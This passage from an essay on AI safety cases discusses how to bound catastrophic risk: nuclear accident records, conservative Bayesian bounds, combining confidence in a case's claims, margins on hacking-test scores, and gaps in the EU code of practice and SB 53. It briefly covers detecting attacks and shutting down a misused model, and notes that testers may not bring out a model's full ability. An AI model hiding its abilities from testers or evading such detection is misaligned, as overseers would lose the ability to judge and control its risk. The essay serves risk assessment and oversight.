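The longer record looks worse for low estimates. Raju counts eight core-damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years worldwide up to 2012, or one per 1,900, which is about ten times the 1975 study's rate. This isn't a fair test of the study's figure, because the count includes Soviet and French designs the study didn't cover, and three of the eight accidents happened at Fukushima after the same tsunami. Raju is mainly criticizing the makers of newer reactors, who claim between one and seven accidents per ten million reactor-years. He argues that the record rules out such figures even if safety has improved a great deal. The reactors that melted were older ones, so the record can't test the new designs directly, but it puts the burden of proof on the manufacturers.

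### Conservative bounds

The NRC's warning suggests handling the two guesses in a more disciplined way, by assuming the worst that experience still allows. Engineers who study software reliability call this conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose a developer can defend only 99% confidence that the yearly risk is below one in a million. The claim doesn't cover the other 1%, so the most pessimistic assumption is that catastrophe is certain in those cases. The chance of a catastrophe next year is then about 1%, or 10,000 times the claimed figure.

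Years without a catastrophe lower the bound because they rule out the most extreme possibilities. After ten such years, the worst belief that fits both the 99% confidence and the track record gives about a 1 in 2,800 chance of catastrophe in the following year. After 100 years, it gives about 1 in 26,000. An analyst who could show that the risk would be at most 1 in 1,000 if the argument failed would get a bound of 1.1 in 100,000 without any track record, as in the flawed-argument example.

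This way, the developer no longer has to invent a full distribution, but the record has to come from the same system under the same conditions. Developers replace AI models within months, so ten years without an incident with weaker models is poor evidence about a stronger one.

Smaller losses can provide evidence sooner. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether the model behind a risk estimate predicts the right number of lesser disasters. In the example above, the expert expects losses over $100 million in one year out of 20. If such losses occur in two of the next five years, someone should reopen the safety case, because the chance of two or more such years is only 2.3% if the expert is right, but 16% if the expert's intervals have 70% coverage. Five years without such losses would be much weaker evidence, because that could easily happen in either case.

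### Confidence in each claim

An analyst can state a confidence for each part of a safety case and combine them, rather than guess at the soundness of the whole. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries this on a small piece of a case about cyberattacks. The claim is that if someone uses the AI for a new kind of attack, the developer will take the system offline within seven days. This depends on noticing the attack within a day, updating the safety case within five more days, and shutting the system down within one more. Adding the assumptions that connect these claims and their evidence makes seven elements.

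Barrett and colleagues combined their confidence in each element in two ways. The first multiplies the confidences, which assumes that the elements are independent. The second adds up the doubts (100% minus each confidence) and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives a lower bound however the doubts are related. With made-up but unremarkable figures, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence behind the three claims, the first method gave about 20% and the second gave a lower bound of zero. To reach 95% for the whole, each element needed a confidence of about 99.3% by either method.

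Few judgements about AI warrant 99.3% confidence, and a full safety case has many more than seven elements. Even 95% confidence in the whole argument would provide only limited assurance. If the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000 when the argument was wrong, the 5% chance of error would alone put the overall yearly risk at 1 in 20,000.

Perversely, a developer who spells out a hidden assumption gets a lower score than one who leaves it hidden, because the stated assumption adds an element to the calculation. Barrett and colleagues therefore agree with the method's designers that the figures are most useful for comparisons, such as which doubt to investigate first, and shouldn't be trusted as absolute values. The process can still improve the safety case. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving outsiders the explicit job of finding flaws, and mention a review of a missile defence system in which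 outsiders discovered that the system could launch by accident.

Making separate arguments for the same conclusion helps more than refining a single one. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of a flaw, both fail only once in 10,000 times. If the chance of catastrophe when both fail is one in a thousand, flaws add one in ten million to the total risk. But even a 0.2% chance of one mistake that undermines both arguments raises that contribution to two in a million. Such a mistake is easy to imagine for AI, because most arguments assume that testers saw everything the model could do. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider in Europe is a better example, because it uses three arguments that rely on largely different physics: tiny black holes would evaporate, any that didn't would be unable to shed their charge, and any that escaped both arguments would have destroyed dense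 stars we can still see.

### Margins, and cases that avoid the tail

A developer can add a safety margin to the expert's worst-case damage estimate instead of estimating the tail precisely, but the margin may have to be very large. In the worked example, a developer who wanted no more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding the planning figure would have to plan for 7.6 times the expert's 95th percentile under the first set of assumptions and 960 times under the last. A tenfold margin would leave a chance of exceeding it of between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 33, depending on the assumptions. The developer has to justify a margin the same way as a probability, with the expert's past coverage and a reason for the assumed shape of the tail.

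Margins are easier to use on test scores. A developer who thinks a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 80% of some set of hacking tasks could add safeguards at 60%. The 20-point gap leaves room for later improvements and for the possibility that testers didn't bring out the model's full ability. That may not be much room, though, given how quickly the Cybench score behind SaferAI's estimates went out of date.

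Other arguments are meant to work without a tail probability. If a model can't help with any step that attackers find difficult, the reasoning goes, it adds little risk, so nobody needs to know how bad the worst attack would be. Barrett and colleagues examined this kind of case. It still needs a tail assumption, because a developer can test a model on known kinds of attack but not on kinds that nobody has thought of. The case therefore relies on spotting new attacks quickly, and someone has to judge how much damage they would do before anyone spots them. The argument is also getting harder to make for cyberattacks because leading models now write exploits so well.

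A safety case can also rely on comparison. The NRC let its staff keep using the Reactor Safety Study to compare reactor designs, because many of the study's errors affect both designs equally. A developer could likewise argue that a new model is no riskier than one already in use. This is reasonable for a single release, but small increases compound over many releases. Ten successive 10% increases would make the latest model 2.6 times as risky as the original.

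*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examines nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, which all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for other events. AI developers can't yet offer most such guarantees, because they train their models instead of designing them part by part. Touzet and colleagues want more research into provably safe systems. Until that research succeeds, AI safety cases will have to rely more on probabilities than those industries do, with less data.

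### What the rules require

Regulators have so far left most of these choices to developers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) recognise that they will often need methods that are "at least the state of the art", unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. Saying that a risk has been conclusively ruled out is a strong claim about the tail, and by Ord and colleagues' argument no single method can fully support it.

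Jackson and colleagues note that the code doesn't define the state of the art in risk modelling and that experts don't agree on what it is. They find the same gap in California's SB 53 and in the safety commitments that developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A template that METR (2025) based on the code lists "appropriate safety margins" without saying how large they should be. Companies' own frameworks mostly limit capabilities, so they often contain no tail estimate to apply a margin to. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no standards like those for cars and aircraft software, which tie the amount of safety work to the level of risk.

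Reporting rough bands instead of exact figures would help a little. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes bands about as wide as a factor of ten where data are scarce. But in the worked example, the same answers from the same expert produced figures from 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 180, a factor of nearly 14,000. Two developers could follow the code, start from those answers and publish figures at opposite ends of that range.

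A regulator could narrow the gap without setting any numbers by requiring each safety case to state the following:

- the highest percentile that the experts actually gave
- the curve the developer used beyond it, and the result with a heavier-tailed one
- how often the same experts' ranges have contained the truth on other questions
- the developer's confidence in the argument, and the reason for thinking the risk would stay low if it failed
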